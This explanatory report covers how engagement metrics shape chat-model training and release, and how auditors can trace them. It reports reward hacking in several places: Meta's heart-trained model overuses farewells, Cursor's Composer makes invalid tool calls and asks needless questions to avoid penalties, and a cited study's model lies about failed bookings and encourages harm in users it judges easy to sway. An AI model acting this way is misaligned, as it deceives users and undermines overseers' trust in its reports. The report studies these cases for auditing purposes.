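# How product metrics enter chat-model training and release, and how an auditor can trace them

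## What are product metrics, and where could they act on a chat model?

A chat assistant is an online service in which a person types a message and a language model writes the reply. The model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the replies are useful. Companies that run chat assistants measure how people use them, as shopping sites and games do. These measurements are called product metrics. Staff use them to set prices or design features, and can also use them to decide how to change the model itself. To find out whether a particular metric influenced a particular model, an auditor has to know how the company computes the metric and how it makes the model.

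### Retention, session length and satisfaction

Retention is the share of users who are still active, or who return, a stated number of days after first use. Suppose that ten people first try an assistant on a Monday. Four use it again on Thursday, and two others skip Thursday but come back on Saturday. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Chai Research, which runs an app for chatting with invented characters, defines retention in a way that counts only the four Thursday users, so retention on day 3 is 40%. Datadog, which sells software for monitoring online products, also offers a count of users who return on a given day or any later one, which would make it 60%. An auditor who finds "day-3 retention" on a launch dashboard, the display of test results and usage metrics that staff consult before a release,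 therefore needs to know which formula was used.

Session length is how long, or for how many turns, a user stays in one conversation or visit. Over the invented week, the ten people hold 20 conversations and send 100 messages, a mean of five messages per conversation. No conversation was actually that length, since fifteen had two messages and five had fourteen. Chai Research used mean conversation length partly because measuring 30-day retention takes thirty days and requires keeping the same users on the same chatbot throughout. The company tested new systems on conversation length first and ran the month-long retention test only on those that beat the previous best. Conversation length also depends on things other than what the model writes. When Irvine and colleagues added one second of delay to the replies, conversations became about 3% shorter.

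A satisfaction signal is a sign of approval or disapproval from a user, such as a thumbs-up, a heart, a star rating or a choice between two answers. In the invented week, the assistant writes 100 replies. Users give eight of them a thumbs-up and two a thumbs-down, so 80% of rated replies are approved, and 90 replies have no rating. Real ratings can also be sparse and mostly positive. Chai's app asked for a rating on 5% of responses, and 84.3% of the ratings it received were the maximum four stars. Asking for a new answer is a less direct sign of displeasure. If users press "regenerate" on five of the 100 replies, the retry rate is 5%.

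Companies differ in which of these metrics they say they care about. OpenAI says in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it doesn't measure success by time spent or clicks, but that it does watch whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) state in *CharacterFlywheel* that engagement is the goal for Meta's social chat models.

### From logged conversation to released model

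Post-training is the training done after a model has learned to continue text from an enormous body of writing. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reduces the best-known recipe to three steps: train a model that can follow users' questions, collect human preferences and train a second model to predict them, then optimise the first model against the second. In a company with a live product, those steps are part of a longer sequence.

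1. Logging: the company stores conversations, along with the ratings, clicks and return visits that go with them.
2. Choice of training data: staff and automatic filters pick a small part of the logs, and add material from other sources, such as answers written by contractors.
3. Supervised fine-tuning: the model learns to imitate example answers, which people or other models have written.
4. Reward-model training: a second model, the reward model, learns from people's choices or reactions to give any response a score. The company can use the scores for rejection sampling, which means generating several responses and keeping the best for training if it scores high enough.
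5. Reinforcement learning: the chat model writes responses, the reward signals rate them, and the training program adjusts the weights so that higher-rated responses become more likely.
6. Choice of checkpoint: training leaves behind several saved versions of the weights, called checkpoints, and staff compare them and keep one or a few.
7. A/B test: the company assigns users at random to the old version or the new one and compares their behaviour.
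8. Launch decision: staff weigh the test results and release the new version or hold it back.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published after the company withdrew an update to GPT-4o, describes the second half of this sequence for ChatGPT. OpenAI combines several weighted reward signals, partly to capture whether users like the answers. It then tests a candidate model on fixed sets of questions, has staff try it and runs safety checks. Finally, it runs a small A/B test and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between side-by-side answers and "usage patterns". User reactions can therefore enter at two separate points, as a training target and as grounds for release.

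The sequence also repeats. Lambert's textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that production systems rarely go through it only once, because teams keep updating the preference data, evaluation prompts and reward models. People who use one release produce the logs for the next. The book also says that companies tend to try new product features in post-training first, where training is faster and cheaper, and then move what succeeds into earlier stages. A preference that began as a product question may therefore end up in an earlier stage than the one where it entered.

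### Four routes into the model

A product metric can act on a chat model by four routes, which differ in what the metric decides.

| Route | What the metric decides | Invented instance |
|---|---|---|
| Label route | The target that a reward model or chat model learns to predict or produce | A reward model learns to predict whether the user will send another message. |
| Data-selection route | Which conversations or responses enter a training set | Engineers fine-tune the model only on conversations of ten turns or more. |
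| Settings route | How training is done: which signal, weight, algorithm or data mixture | An engineer doubles the weight of a "warmth" score because an earlier model trained that way had better day-7 retention. |
| Model-selection route | Which finished checkpoint the company keeps or releases | Two checkpoints pass the safety tests, and the company releases the one whose test users came back more often. |

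Only the label route leaves the metric, or a direct trace of it, in a training file. A metric is usually an average over many users, but training works on single examples, so the company has to break the average down into the individual events behind it. For example, a response gets a 1 if the user wrote again and a 0 if the user left. These labels stay in the reward model's training file, where an auditor can check them against the usage logs. They might not appear in the chat model's training files, because the chat model may learn only from the reward model's scores.

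When a metric is used to select data, the training file contains the conversations that passed the filter but not the reason they were selected. The filtering rule is in a script or a database query. An auditor who also has the full logs might notice that short conversations are missing, but would still have to show that somebody meant to remove them. A changed weight leaves even less evidence, because the configuration file contains the new number but not the retention chart that led to the change. When a metric is used to choose between two finished checkpoints, both may have been trained on identical data, and the reason for the choice is in a dashboard, a message thread or somebody's memory of a meeting. A company could therefore truthfully say that it does not train on retention, even if it uses retention to choose which model its users get.

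### Lineage graphs and lineage audits

Reconstructing such a path requires provenance, which the World Wide Web Consortium's (W3C) *PROV-DM* defines as information about the "entities, activities, and people involved in producing a piece of data or thing". W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013) gives an example. A blogger named Betty suspects an error in a newspaper's chart of crime figures and retrieves the chart's provenance record. It shows that Derek, working for a firm called Chart Generators Inc, used a government dataset and a list of regions to group the figures by region, then drew the chart from the grouped figures. Betty now knows the few places where the error could have arisen and whom to ask about it.

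A lineage graph does the same for a chat model. It is a diagram of data, models, runs and decisions, with an arrow from each item to whatever it fed into. (W3C's arrows point the other way, from the result back to the source.) One path might lead from a log of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to a reward model's training file, then through a training run to the reward model, and on through reinforcement learning to a checkpoint. A separate arrow would run from an A/B result directly to the launch decision. The W3C model treats every revision as a new entity, so if reactions to version 5 help to train version 6, the graph shows a chain of versions rather than a loop.

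Existing graphs often cover less than this. In *Tracing the Roots*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2026) built a graph whose nodes are all post-training datasets. They started from 83 widely used public datasets, used AI agents to find sources in the documentation, and ended with 430 datasets and 971 links between them. They found inherited material that nobody had declared. For example, the dataset Caco-1.3M had inherited about 38% of the questions in the mathematics benchmark Omni-Math from its upstream sources. User reactions used to filter one dataset could likewise affect every dataset built on it.

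A graph made only of datasets, however, cannot record a changed weight or a launch meeting. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) reports in a literature review that researchers in medicine and other safety-critical fields have linked data curation, model training and approval decisions in one structure that software can search. One of the systems it covers, AIPassport, also presents the record in a form that auditors can read. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists the model, its inputs and its parameters as the provenance of anything a model infers. A reward model's score is such an inference, so the record of a stored score is incomplete unless it identifies the reward model that produced it.

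A lineage audit reconstructs the lineage graph from evidence and tests whether it is complete and true. A graph is incomplete if, for example, staff based a launch decision on a retention chart that no record mentions. It is untrue if the release form gives a safety score as the reason for choosing the model, but the dates show that staff chose the model before anyone had computed that score.

### What a rising metric can mean

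OpenAI takes return visits to show that the product "is useful enough to come back to". That is often fair, but people can also return to an assistant because it flatters them or because they have come to depend on it. OpenAI also notes that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. By the same logic, a long session may mean that the user got the answer late or never got it.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested this in two experiments with 1,604 participants. ("Sycophantic" describes a model that agrees with and flatters its users too readily.) In one experiment, participants read about a hypothetical personal conflict, and in the other they discussed one live with a model. In both, the model either endorsed the user's conduct or did not. Participants rated the endorsing model's responses 9% higher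 in quality and put their likelihood of using it again 13% higher. They were also less willing to repair the conflict, by 28% in the hypothetical experiment and 10% in the live one. In the live experiment, the other model was instructed to treat the user's actions as unjustified, so some of the gap may reflect dislike of being criticized more than a preference for flattery.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared sycophantic, neutral and challenging assistants. Of 500 people who tried all three, 54.6% most wanted to keep talking to the sycophantic one, and they tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. In a separate three-week experiment with 1,364 people, those assigned the sycophantic assistant reported slightly lower satisfaction with their real-world social interactions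 than those assigned the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), but they did not spend measurably less time with other people.

Other results suggest that more flattery does not always earn more approval. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave one model four sets of instructions. The model kept to accurate answers under pressure 81.9% of the time when told to put accuracy first, 59.6% with no special instructions, and 8.7% when told to flatter heavily. Users found the accurate version the least satisfying of the four, but they were no more satisfied with the flattering versions than with the uninstructed one, which already agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time on one benchmark. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that participants, if anything, disliked a chatbot made more sycophantic than its default. They preferred the newer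 GPT-5.2 to GPT-4o, rating it more useful and more enjoyable.

These findings are compatible if approval rises as an assistant goes from blunt to agreeable, then levels off near the point where commercial models already are. That is a guess, and the experiments measured ratings, stated intentions and choices within a study, not whether customers came back unprompted. They do show that people can be more satisfied with less accurate answers. Retention might therefore rise because answers became better or because they became more comfortable to hear, and the metric doesn't distinguish between the two. An auditor who shows that retention determined which model a company released would still need evidence of how the model affects its users to establish whether that choice harmed anyone.

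## How do user reactions become a reward model's training labels?

Users rarely label an assistant's responses, so a company that wants to train a reward model on their behaviour has to derive the labels from what they do. In published work, Chai Research used the point at which each conversation stopped, and Meta used a heart-shaped reaction. Both companies also compared possible labels by how they related to user retention, so retention influenced what went into the training files even though it does not appear in them.

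### Chai's labels: where the conversation stopped

Irvine and colleagues define mean conversation length as

MCL(D) = (1 / |D|) × Σ |C|

where D is a set of conversations, |D| is how many there are, and |C| is the number of exchanges in conversation C (one user message and one response make an exchange). On Chai's app this average was unstable, because half of all conversations had ten messages or fewer while one in a thousand had more than 5,000. The company therefore left out conversations of more than 100 messages. One odd result is that a conversation that grows from 90 messages to 110 drops out and can lower the average.

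To get a label for each response, Chai assumed that the last K responses of a conversation had failed to engage the user and that all the earlier ones had succeeded. In other words, a response gets a 1 if the user went on to send at least K more messages, and a 0 otherwise. For a conversation with six responses and K = 2, the labels are:

| Response | User messages sent after it | Label |
|---|---|---|
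| 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 |

Each row of Chai's dataset contains a conversation up to and including one response, so this conversation produces six rows. The dataset has 50 million rows. Chai trained versions of GPT-2, a small language model, to read the most recent part of a conversation and estimate the probability that the latest response is labeled 1.

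The rule doesn't account for why the user stopped. Someone who leaves because their train has arrived produces the same two zeros as someone who leaves because they are bored. Chai limited non-paying users to 70 messages a day, and its data show a spike of conversations of exactly that length. The rule would mark the last responses in those conversations as unengaging, although the users had continued for as long as the app let them. Many random errors cancel out over millions of rows, but the error from the message limit mainly affects the free users who were most absorbed.

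Chai's app generated several responses to each message, usually four, and showed the user the one that the reward model scored highest. This is called best-of-N selection, and it doesn't change the chat model's weights. Chai had trained the chat model itself on novels and other literature, and conversation length affected the responses through the separate reward model. An auditor who examined only the chat model and its training data would therefore find no sign of the metric.

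To measure the effect, Chai randomly assigned users to the chatbot with or without a reward model and tracked conversation length for twelve hours, or longer if a group had fewer than 20,000 sessions. Its thirty-day retention tests followed new users, with at least 10,000 in each group. Irvine and colleagues report gains of up to 70% in conversation length and more than 30% in retention. However, the largest gain in the paper's tables is about 51%, and some results in the text are still placeholders such as "X%".

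One thirty-day experiment compared reward models trained on three different labels. The first model predicted whether the conversation would continue, the second whether the user would accept the response without pressing "regenerate", and the third whether both would happen.

| Label | Change in conversation length | Change in retry rate | Change in day-30 retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
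| No retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The label that lengthened conversations the most improved retention the least. Chai used the combined label in its next experiments, with larger reward models. The paper doesn't explain why, but the combined label ranked first on only one of the three measures, retention, and its lead there over the no-retry label is within the margin of error. A training file built this way records whether the user continued and whether they retried, but not day-30 retention.

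### Meta's labels: hearts, chosen with an eye on retention

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, explain more explicitly how they chose a label. They worked on Meta's general chatbot, Meta AI, where users can press and hold a response to give it a heart. They say that the choice of signal often begins with "vibes". They wanted a signal that was plentiful, clearly positive or negative, and correlated with long-term satisfaction, which they measured by retention.

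To compare signals, they tested how users' reactions on their first day related to whether they were active between days 8 and 14. They used logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of an outcome change with each factor, and adjusted for how many prompts each user sent and how many images they generated on the first day. A heart ratio ten percentage points higher was associated with 1.08 times the odds of being active in the later period. The figure was 1.05 for thumbs-up and 0.93 for thumbs-down.

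Odds ratios can make effects seem larger than they are. If 40% of users stay, their odds of staying are 0.40 / 0.60, or about 0.667. Multiplying by 1.08, the odds ratio for ten more points of hearts, gives 0.72, which corresponds to a probability of 0.72 / 1.72, or 41.9%. Ten more points of hearts are therefore associated with about two more points of retention, and ten more points of thumbs-up with 1.2. Ten points is also a very large increase for hearts, which appear on only about 0.1% of messages. The correlation may not be causal either. People who already like the assistant may both give hearts and come back, in which case a model that gets more hearts won't necessarily increase retention.

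Meta built a training set of one million examples. Each contains up to ten turns of conversation, the latest prompt, the response, and a label of 1 if the response received a heart or 0 if it didn't. A random million would have contained about 1,000 hearts, too few to learn much from, so Meta raised their share to 10%. It then trained a classifier called P[Love], based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, to predict the label. Given one response with a heart and one without, P[Love] scores the first higher about 85% of the time. Its scores overstate the probability of a heart because hearts are a hundred times more common in the training set than in the app. Responses from a chat model that Meta had trained without P[Love] averaged a score of 0.022, against a real heart rate of 0.001.

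A label of zero, meaning no heart, is harder to interpret than a label of one. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) points out that satisfied users may not react, and that some kinds of response attract more reactions than others. A correct answer about a tax form, for example, may please its reader and get no heart. A heart also applies to a single answer, whereas the side-by-side choices that OpenAI collects show which of two answers to the same prompt a user preferred. Han and colleagues tested how much this matters by taking a public dataset of paired answers and removing one answer from each pair. A reward model trained on the remaining answers was only 3% less accurate at picking the preferred answer. That suggests that single reactions can work when the labels are good, but the labels in this test came from deliberate comparisons rather than hearts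 given in conversation.

An auditor who opened Meta's training file would find conversations and heart labels, and could correctly infer that P[Love] learned to predict hearts. The file would not show that Meta preferred hearts to thumbs-up partly because of a regression analysis of retention. Retention therefore entered by the settings route when staff chose the signal, one step before the hearts themselves entered by the label route. The evidence for that earlier step is the regression and whatever staff wrote about it.

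### What happened when Meta trained on hearts

Meta next trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that differed only in the weight on P[Love]. All three used a helpfulness reward with a weight of 0.7 and a safety reward weighted at 0.3, both learned from paid annotators' judgements. Meta then tested the versions on real users, with at least a million prompts for each.

| Version | Weight on P[Love] | Hearts, compared with baseline | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Responses containing "bye" |
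|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The increases in hearts are small in absolute terms. A million responses from the baseline model received about 1,000 hearts, compared with 1,097 for the moderate version and 1,280 for the aggressive one. The 95% confidence interval for the moderate version's relative increase runs from under 1% to about 19%. This interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one user can give many hearts.

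For the more aggressive of their two heart-trained versions, Han and colleagues' figures don't support the claim in their introduction that they raised hearts by up to 28% "while maintaining helpfulness and safety". That version's helpfulness score fell by 16%, although the scale has no natural zero, so this doesn't mean that its answers were 16% less helpful. Both versions also broke safety rules more often than the baseline on a fixed set of test prompts.

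Reading the responses showed that many of the hearts came from a more cheerful tone with more exclamation marks and, in the aggressive version, from overused phrases such as "bye, sending love!" People often give a heart as they leave a conversation, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as an average message to have one. When one user kept typing gibberish, the aggressive version repeatedly said goodbye. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward in a way its developers didn't intend. Nie and colleagues, who work on Meta's social characters, found a similar bias towards farewells in thumbs-up data and kept their models of user reactions out of direct reinforcement learning.

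Chai and Meta both consulted retention in choosing their labels, but their rules can label the same message differently. If a conversation ends after "bye, sending love!", Chai labels the message 0, whereas Meta labels it 1 if the user pressed the heart. Han and colleagues report hearts from their live test but not retention, so their results don't show whether more users came back as hearts increased.

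P[Love] was also useful for predicting the results of A/B tests. Han and colleagues took ten earlier models, none of them trained for hearts, and scored their responses to the same 10,000 prompts. The average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in the rate of heart reactions that Meta had measured in A/B tests of those models. They propose using the score to screen models before users see them, so that Meta could hold back any model likely to lose hearts. Hearts would then affect which models are released, even if those models were trained without a reward model based on hearts.

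They recommend combining this gate with checks of helpfulness, factuality and safety, because P[Love] mostly measures positive tone and is poor at telling factual responses from non-factual ones. The aggressive version shows why the other checks are needed. Its average P[Love] score was 33% above the baseline's, and its rate of heart reactions in live use was 28% higher. The prediction was therefore roughly right, and the model would have passed the gate despite its goodbyes.

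### Live feedback in coding assistants

Coding assistants get far more feedback than chatbots do, because a programmer has to accept or reject each suggestion. Cursor, a code editor, has a feature called Tab that predicts the user's next edit and receives over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes training Tab directly on whether users accept its suggestions, without a reward model. In the paper's simplified example, the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25. The model therefore does best by showing a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%.

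The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted about as many suggestions per request as before and had fewer bad ones to dismiss. This is an improvement, but someone who saw only the acceptance rate could think the model had become much better at writing code.

Cursor has since applied the idea to Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that the company collects users' responses, updates the weights, runs tests and can release a new checkpoint every five hours. In an A/B test, Composer's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the user's code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. The new version was also 10.3% faster, which may explain some of the fall in complaints, since delay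 alone shortened conversations on Chai's app.

Cursor's Composer model also learned to exploit its reward. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, such as a badly formed command to read a file. The model began making invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, which spared it a negative reward. Later, it began asking clarifying questions to avoid risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when real people are trying to get work done, but user dissatisfaction corrects a model only if the company records it and includes it in the reward. In the first case, Cursor was discarding the examples that would have counted against the model. In the second, staff noticed the problem by monitoring how often the model edited code.

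*Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Tencent trains a coding assistant on the code that programmers finally keep. When the assistant makes a suggestion, the system records the code before and after the cursor. Once the programmer has moved on, it extracts whatever code is now between those two points. Another language model trims this code to the length of a single suggestion, and the assistant learns to produce it. A/B tests also helped the team decide how many training examples of each kind to include. Over five months, the share of suggestions that Tencent Cloud programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Outside users accepted 37.6% of the new model's suggestions, compared with 25.0% of the old model's. The five-month figures compare earlier and later periods, so other changes may have contributed to the rise. Dong and colleagues also acknowledge that the code a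 programmer keeps may be a quick workaround.

Cursor uses users' clicks on suggestions as a training reward, while Microsoft uses them to evaluate finished versions of its model. In *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), a language model grades each suggestion during reinforcement learning, and the company measures acceptances, dismissals and "recurring engagement" in A/B tests.

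### Do reactions represent users better than paid annotators do?

Han and colleagues argue that the usual method trains a model to satisfy paid annotators rather than its users. Annotators follow guidelines written by researchers, while users have their own goals, circumstances and values. A model trained on annotators' judgements can therefore become good at following the guidelines without becoming more useful to users.

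In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on 186,000 examples of feedback extracted from a public collection of chatbot conversations. It performed as well as conventional reward models, or better, and improved as the number of different users grew. This improvement suggests that a few annotators cannot fully stand in for all users.

Users' written replies can also give a model information it couldn't work out alone. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, planted errors in good answers and asked models to revise them, with or without a simulated user's comment explaining how to fix the error. The comment raised the share of errors fixed from 86% to 96% for a strong model and from 43% to 78% for a small one. With comments from 1,000 real conversations, the strong model's success rate rose from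 70% to 89%. But on the real conversations, a revision succeeded if a judging model rated it as addressing the comment, which favored revisions made with the comment in view. People's assessments agreed only weakly with the judging model's.

The same experiment suggests that earlier researchers may have found user feedback unhelpful because automatic graders missed the improvements it produced. Don-Yehiya and colleagues selected real conversations in which the revision made with the user's comment fixed the problem and the revision made without it did not. They then asked a strong model which revision was better. It chose the fixed one 34% of the time when the strong model had written the revisions, and 54% when the small model had. This is evidence against relying only on automatic graders. It is weaker support for using heart reactions, because a comment like "you forgot the WHERE clause"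 contains far more information than a heart does.

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a way to train on such replies without labels. Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, gets a paragraph, and writes back, "I said YES or NO only." The method measures how adding the complaint to the model's context changes the probability of each word in the original paragraph. Training then discourages the words that became less likely and encourages those that became more likely. Because the method uses no labels or reward model, an auditor would find no label file even though users' reactions had changed the weights directly.

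*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reports that training on users' written replies improved results on one benchmark but not on a harder one. Many comments also apply only to the person who wrote them. In an example from Don-Yehiya and colleagues, a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should have been vegan. Their filter classified fewer than half of the comments as applying to everyone who asked the same question.

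Meta's results fit the argument for users less well. About one message in a thousand gets a heart, and hearts cluster in conversations about personal bonds, recommendations and personal writing. In the live test, they rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. P[Love] may represent the people in those conversations fairly well, but it provides little information about someone who wants help with a spreadsheet and never reacts to messages. Han and colleagues could reply that the fall in helpfulness reflects annotators' tastes, which they set out to escape. That might explain the moderate version's small loss, but it is a poor explanation for a chatbot that keeps saying goodbye to someone who hasn't left.

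Users can also reward responses that harm them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a safety-tuned Llama 3 model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The model learned to say that a booking had succeeded when it had failed and the user couldn't see the error. It also learned to encourage drug use or violence by simulated users who wanted that support and rewarded the model for giving it. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training.

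Williams and colleagues built the simulated users to reward bad answers, so the experiment doesn't show how often real people would do so. More importantly, when they made only 2% of the simulated users easy to influence, the model learned to recognise those users from cues in the conversation and gave them harmful encouragement, while behaving normally with the other 98%. It often scored no worse than the original model on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. An average satisfaction score would also be unlikely to reveal the problem, because the users who received the harmful answers gave them a thumbs-up.

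## What does Meta's published pipeline show, stage by stage?

The experiments with hearts and conversation endings each cover one or two steps of chat-model development. *CharacterFlywheel*, which Nie and colleagues published in March 2026, is the fullest public account of how engagement is used throughout a pipeline. It describes the models behind the characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Between January 2024 and April 2025, the team built fifteen versions, seven before the public launch in July 2024 and eight after.

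The launch was of AI Studio, which Meta (2024) said would let anyone design a character and keep it private or share it. In August 2026 Meta stopped people from creating or editing characters. Existing characters remain active and are moving to newer models, so Meta is probably phasing out the fifteen versions. It could still use their logs and reward models to develop their successors.

### Choosing conversations from the logs

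Each cycle starts with conversations from users of the deployed characters and from internal testers. Automatic checks remove unsafe material and identifying details. The team then samples for diversity and sets quotas by conversation depth, which is the number of turns so far. (One of Meta's two engagement metrics is also called depth but measures something else.) The model is given each selected conversation up to some point as a prompt and writes the next reply.

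The team wanted prompts that its latest model handled badly, since those are the most useful for training. A standard way to find them is to generate several responses to each prompt, score the responses with a reward model, and keep the prompts with the lowest average score. On Meta's traffic, long conversations got systematically lower scores regardless of the quality of the reply, and selecting prompts by average score over-represented role-play and romantic prompts fourfold.

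This happens because annotators compare responses to the same prompt. The preference reward model therefore learns which of two replies should score higher, but its training doesn't make scores comparable across prompts. Nie and colleagues switched to the spread of scores within a prompt. Suppose four responses to one prompt score 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3, and four responses to another score 0.1, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.9. The first prompt looks harder by average score, but selecting by spread favors the second, where the chat model sometimes does well and sometimes badly, and where training can teach it the difference.

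This is an unintended example of the data-selection route. Sampling with a reward model built to recognise engaging replies would have filled the training set with romance. An auditor reading the sampling rule would see only an instruction to prefer low scores, with no mention of romance or engagement. Nie and colleagues don't say whether any released version was trained on the skewed sample, and their description of the training method still lists low scores as one reason for choosing a prompt.

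Old conversations also carry the habits of the model that took part in them. To test this, the team removed all emojis from the text its reward model scored, so that emojis could not raise the score. The average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning, because the chat model copied the style of earlier turns in the prompts. A habit that one version learned because users or annotators liked it can therefore pass to the next version through the logs, even after the team has corrected the reward.

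### Teaching reward models what is engaging

Annotators rank alternative responses by how engaging they are. Meta trains two kinds of reward model on the rankings: a pointwise model, which scores one response at a time, and a pairwise model, which compares two. The company's goal shapes the labels through the instructions to annotators, but the labels include no data on user behaviour. Meta later runs A/B tests to check whether the annotators' idea of an engaging reply matches what users do.

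A reward model can't match annotators' preferences very closely, because people disagree about what is engaging. When tested on the newest batch of data, the pointwise model from December 2024 picked the annotators' preferred response 74% of the time in fixed conversations and 67% in live ones. Earlier reward models scored only 50% to 55% on live conversations collected after their own training data, hardly better than chance, so the team kept retraining them.

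Two other models do learn from users, by the label route. One estimates p(continue), the chance that the user will reply within ten minutes, and the other estimates p(thumb up). The ten-minute limit makes p(continue) a different measure from Chai's label, which counted later messages. Users who take longer than ten minutes to reply count as having left, even if they come back, and a quick complaint counts as continuing the conversation.

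Nie and colleagues found four biases in these user-signal models. The first is delayed feedback. Users often skip the thumbs-up on a clarifying question and give it to the concrete answer that follows, so the model scores wordy answers above useful questions. Second, thumbs-up are biased towards farewells, as Meta found with hearts. Third, the ratio of positive to negative reactions differs between topics, say romantic role-play and image generation, so a model can predict reactions well from the topic without assessing the reply. Finally, the models give too much weight to the mood of earlier turns, so a poor reply in a happy conversation can score well.

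Because of these biases and a failed release in November 2024, the team kept the user-signal models out of reinforcement learning and used them only as extra scores for ranking candidates in rejection sampling. Han and colleagues, by contrast, had trained a chat model directly on P[Love]. Ranking is a gentler use because it can only choose among replies that a model has already written, while reinforcement learning keeps moving the model towards higher-scoring replies, including ones it would hardly ever have produced before.

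The restraint is limited, however, because reinforcement learning on the reward model trained on annotators' rankings is likely to raise p(continue) too. In a small study, p(continue) and p(thumb up) correlated highly with that reward model and led to similar conclusions about which version was better.

### Rejection sampling and fine-tuning

The published algorithm for rejection sampling takes a set of prompts, a pool of chat models and a reward model r, and does the following for each prompt X:

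1. Choose the model in the pool that is most suitable for X.
2. Generate k responses, Y₁ to Yₖ.
3. Compute r(X, Yⱼ) for each response and find the highest score.
4. If that score is at least a threshold τ, add the prompt and its best response to the training set. Otherwise add nothing.

Suppose k = 4 and the responses score 0.31, 0.44, 0.58 and 0.72. With a threshold of 0.6, the last response goes into the training set, but with a threshold of 0.8, none of them do. The pool includes models with 405 billion parameters, although the team deployed only 70-billion-parameter ones, so a released model can have learned from the responses of a larger, undeployed model.

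Nie and colleagues' algorithm has one reward model, and they mention the user-signal scores only later, in a discussion of lessons learned. In an invented example, response A gets 0.72 from the reward model and a p(continue) of 0.40, while response B gets 0.70 and 0.65. The reward model alone would rank A first, but if the two scores count equally, B wins by 0.675 to 0.56 and the chat model is trained to imitate it. To explain that choice, an auditor would need the rejected response, both scores and the weights, but Nie and colleagues give no weights.

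Supervised fine-tuning starts from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and uses six kinds of data: rejection-sampled responses to internal chats, rejection-sampled responses to user traffic, safety examples, examples of using tools such as image generation and search, fixes for particular failures, and Llama 3.1's own training examples. The model then goes through a short round of direct preference optimisation (DPO), where it learns from pairs of better and worse responses. Nie and colleagues treat DPO as a small patch for urgent safety and style problems, and use reinforcement learning for most of the work on engagement.

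The starting point is unclear because the first version dates from March 2024, but Meta did not release Llama 3.1 to the public until July. The early versions may have used an unreleased checkpoint or a different base model. An auditor would have to settle this before drawing any arrows in the lineage graph. The answer also affects how much of the later improvement can be credited to Meta's method.

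### How test results chose the training settings

The settings route is the best documented of the four because Nie and colleagues report A/B tests in which the two versions differed only in their training.

One test compared the online form of DPO the team had been using with a variant of GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). In online DPO, the model generates responses during training and learns from pairs of them. In the GRPO variant, the model generates a group of responses to a prompt, and training raises the probability of each in proportion to how far its score exceeds the group's average. Both versions started from the same checkpoint and used the same data. Among test users, the GRPO version had 1.52% more engagement breadth, a measure of how regularly people use the characters, so the team used GRPO to train later models. The team attributes the gain to GRPO's use of the scores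 of every response in the group.

Another test compared a version trained on prompts from conversations with the latest model to one trained on prompts from conversations with earlier models. The newer prompts gave 10.6% more depth, which measures how much people use the characters, and 1.6% more breadth. That is a large effect for a change in which logs to use, and it gives the company a reason to keep collecting new conversations and feed them back into training quickly.

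After version 12 did badly in an A/B test with users and used too many emojis, the team also changed its annotation guidelines and data mixture for the next three versions. The later preference data therefore depend partly on an A/B result that they do not include, much as Meta's heart labels depend on a regression.

### Seven days with a tenth of the traffic

Nie and colleagues ran an A/B test for every model update and for promising changes to the training recipe. Each arm typically received 10% of traffic, and the results covered one week. They define their two main metrics as follows:

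breadth = (1 / n) × Σ (periods in which user i engaged / periods in the test)

depth = Σ Sᵢ / (number of users with Sᵢ > 0)

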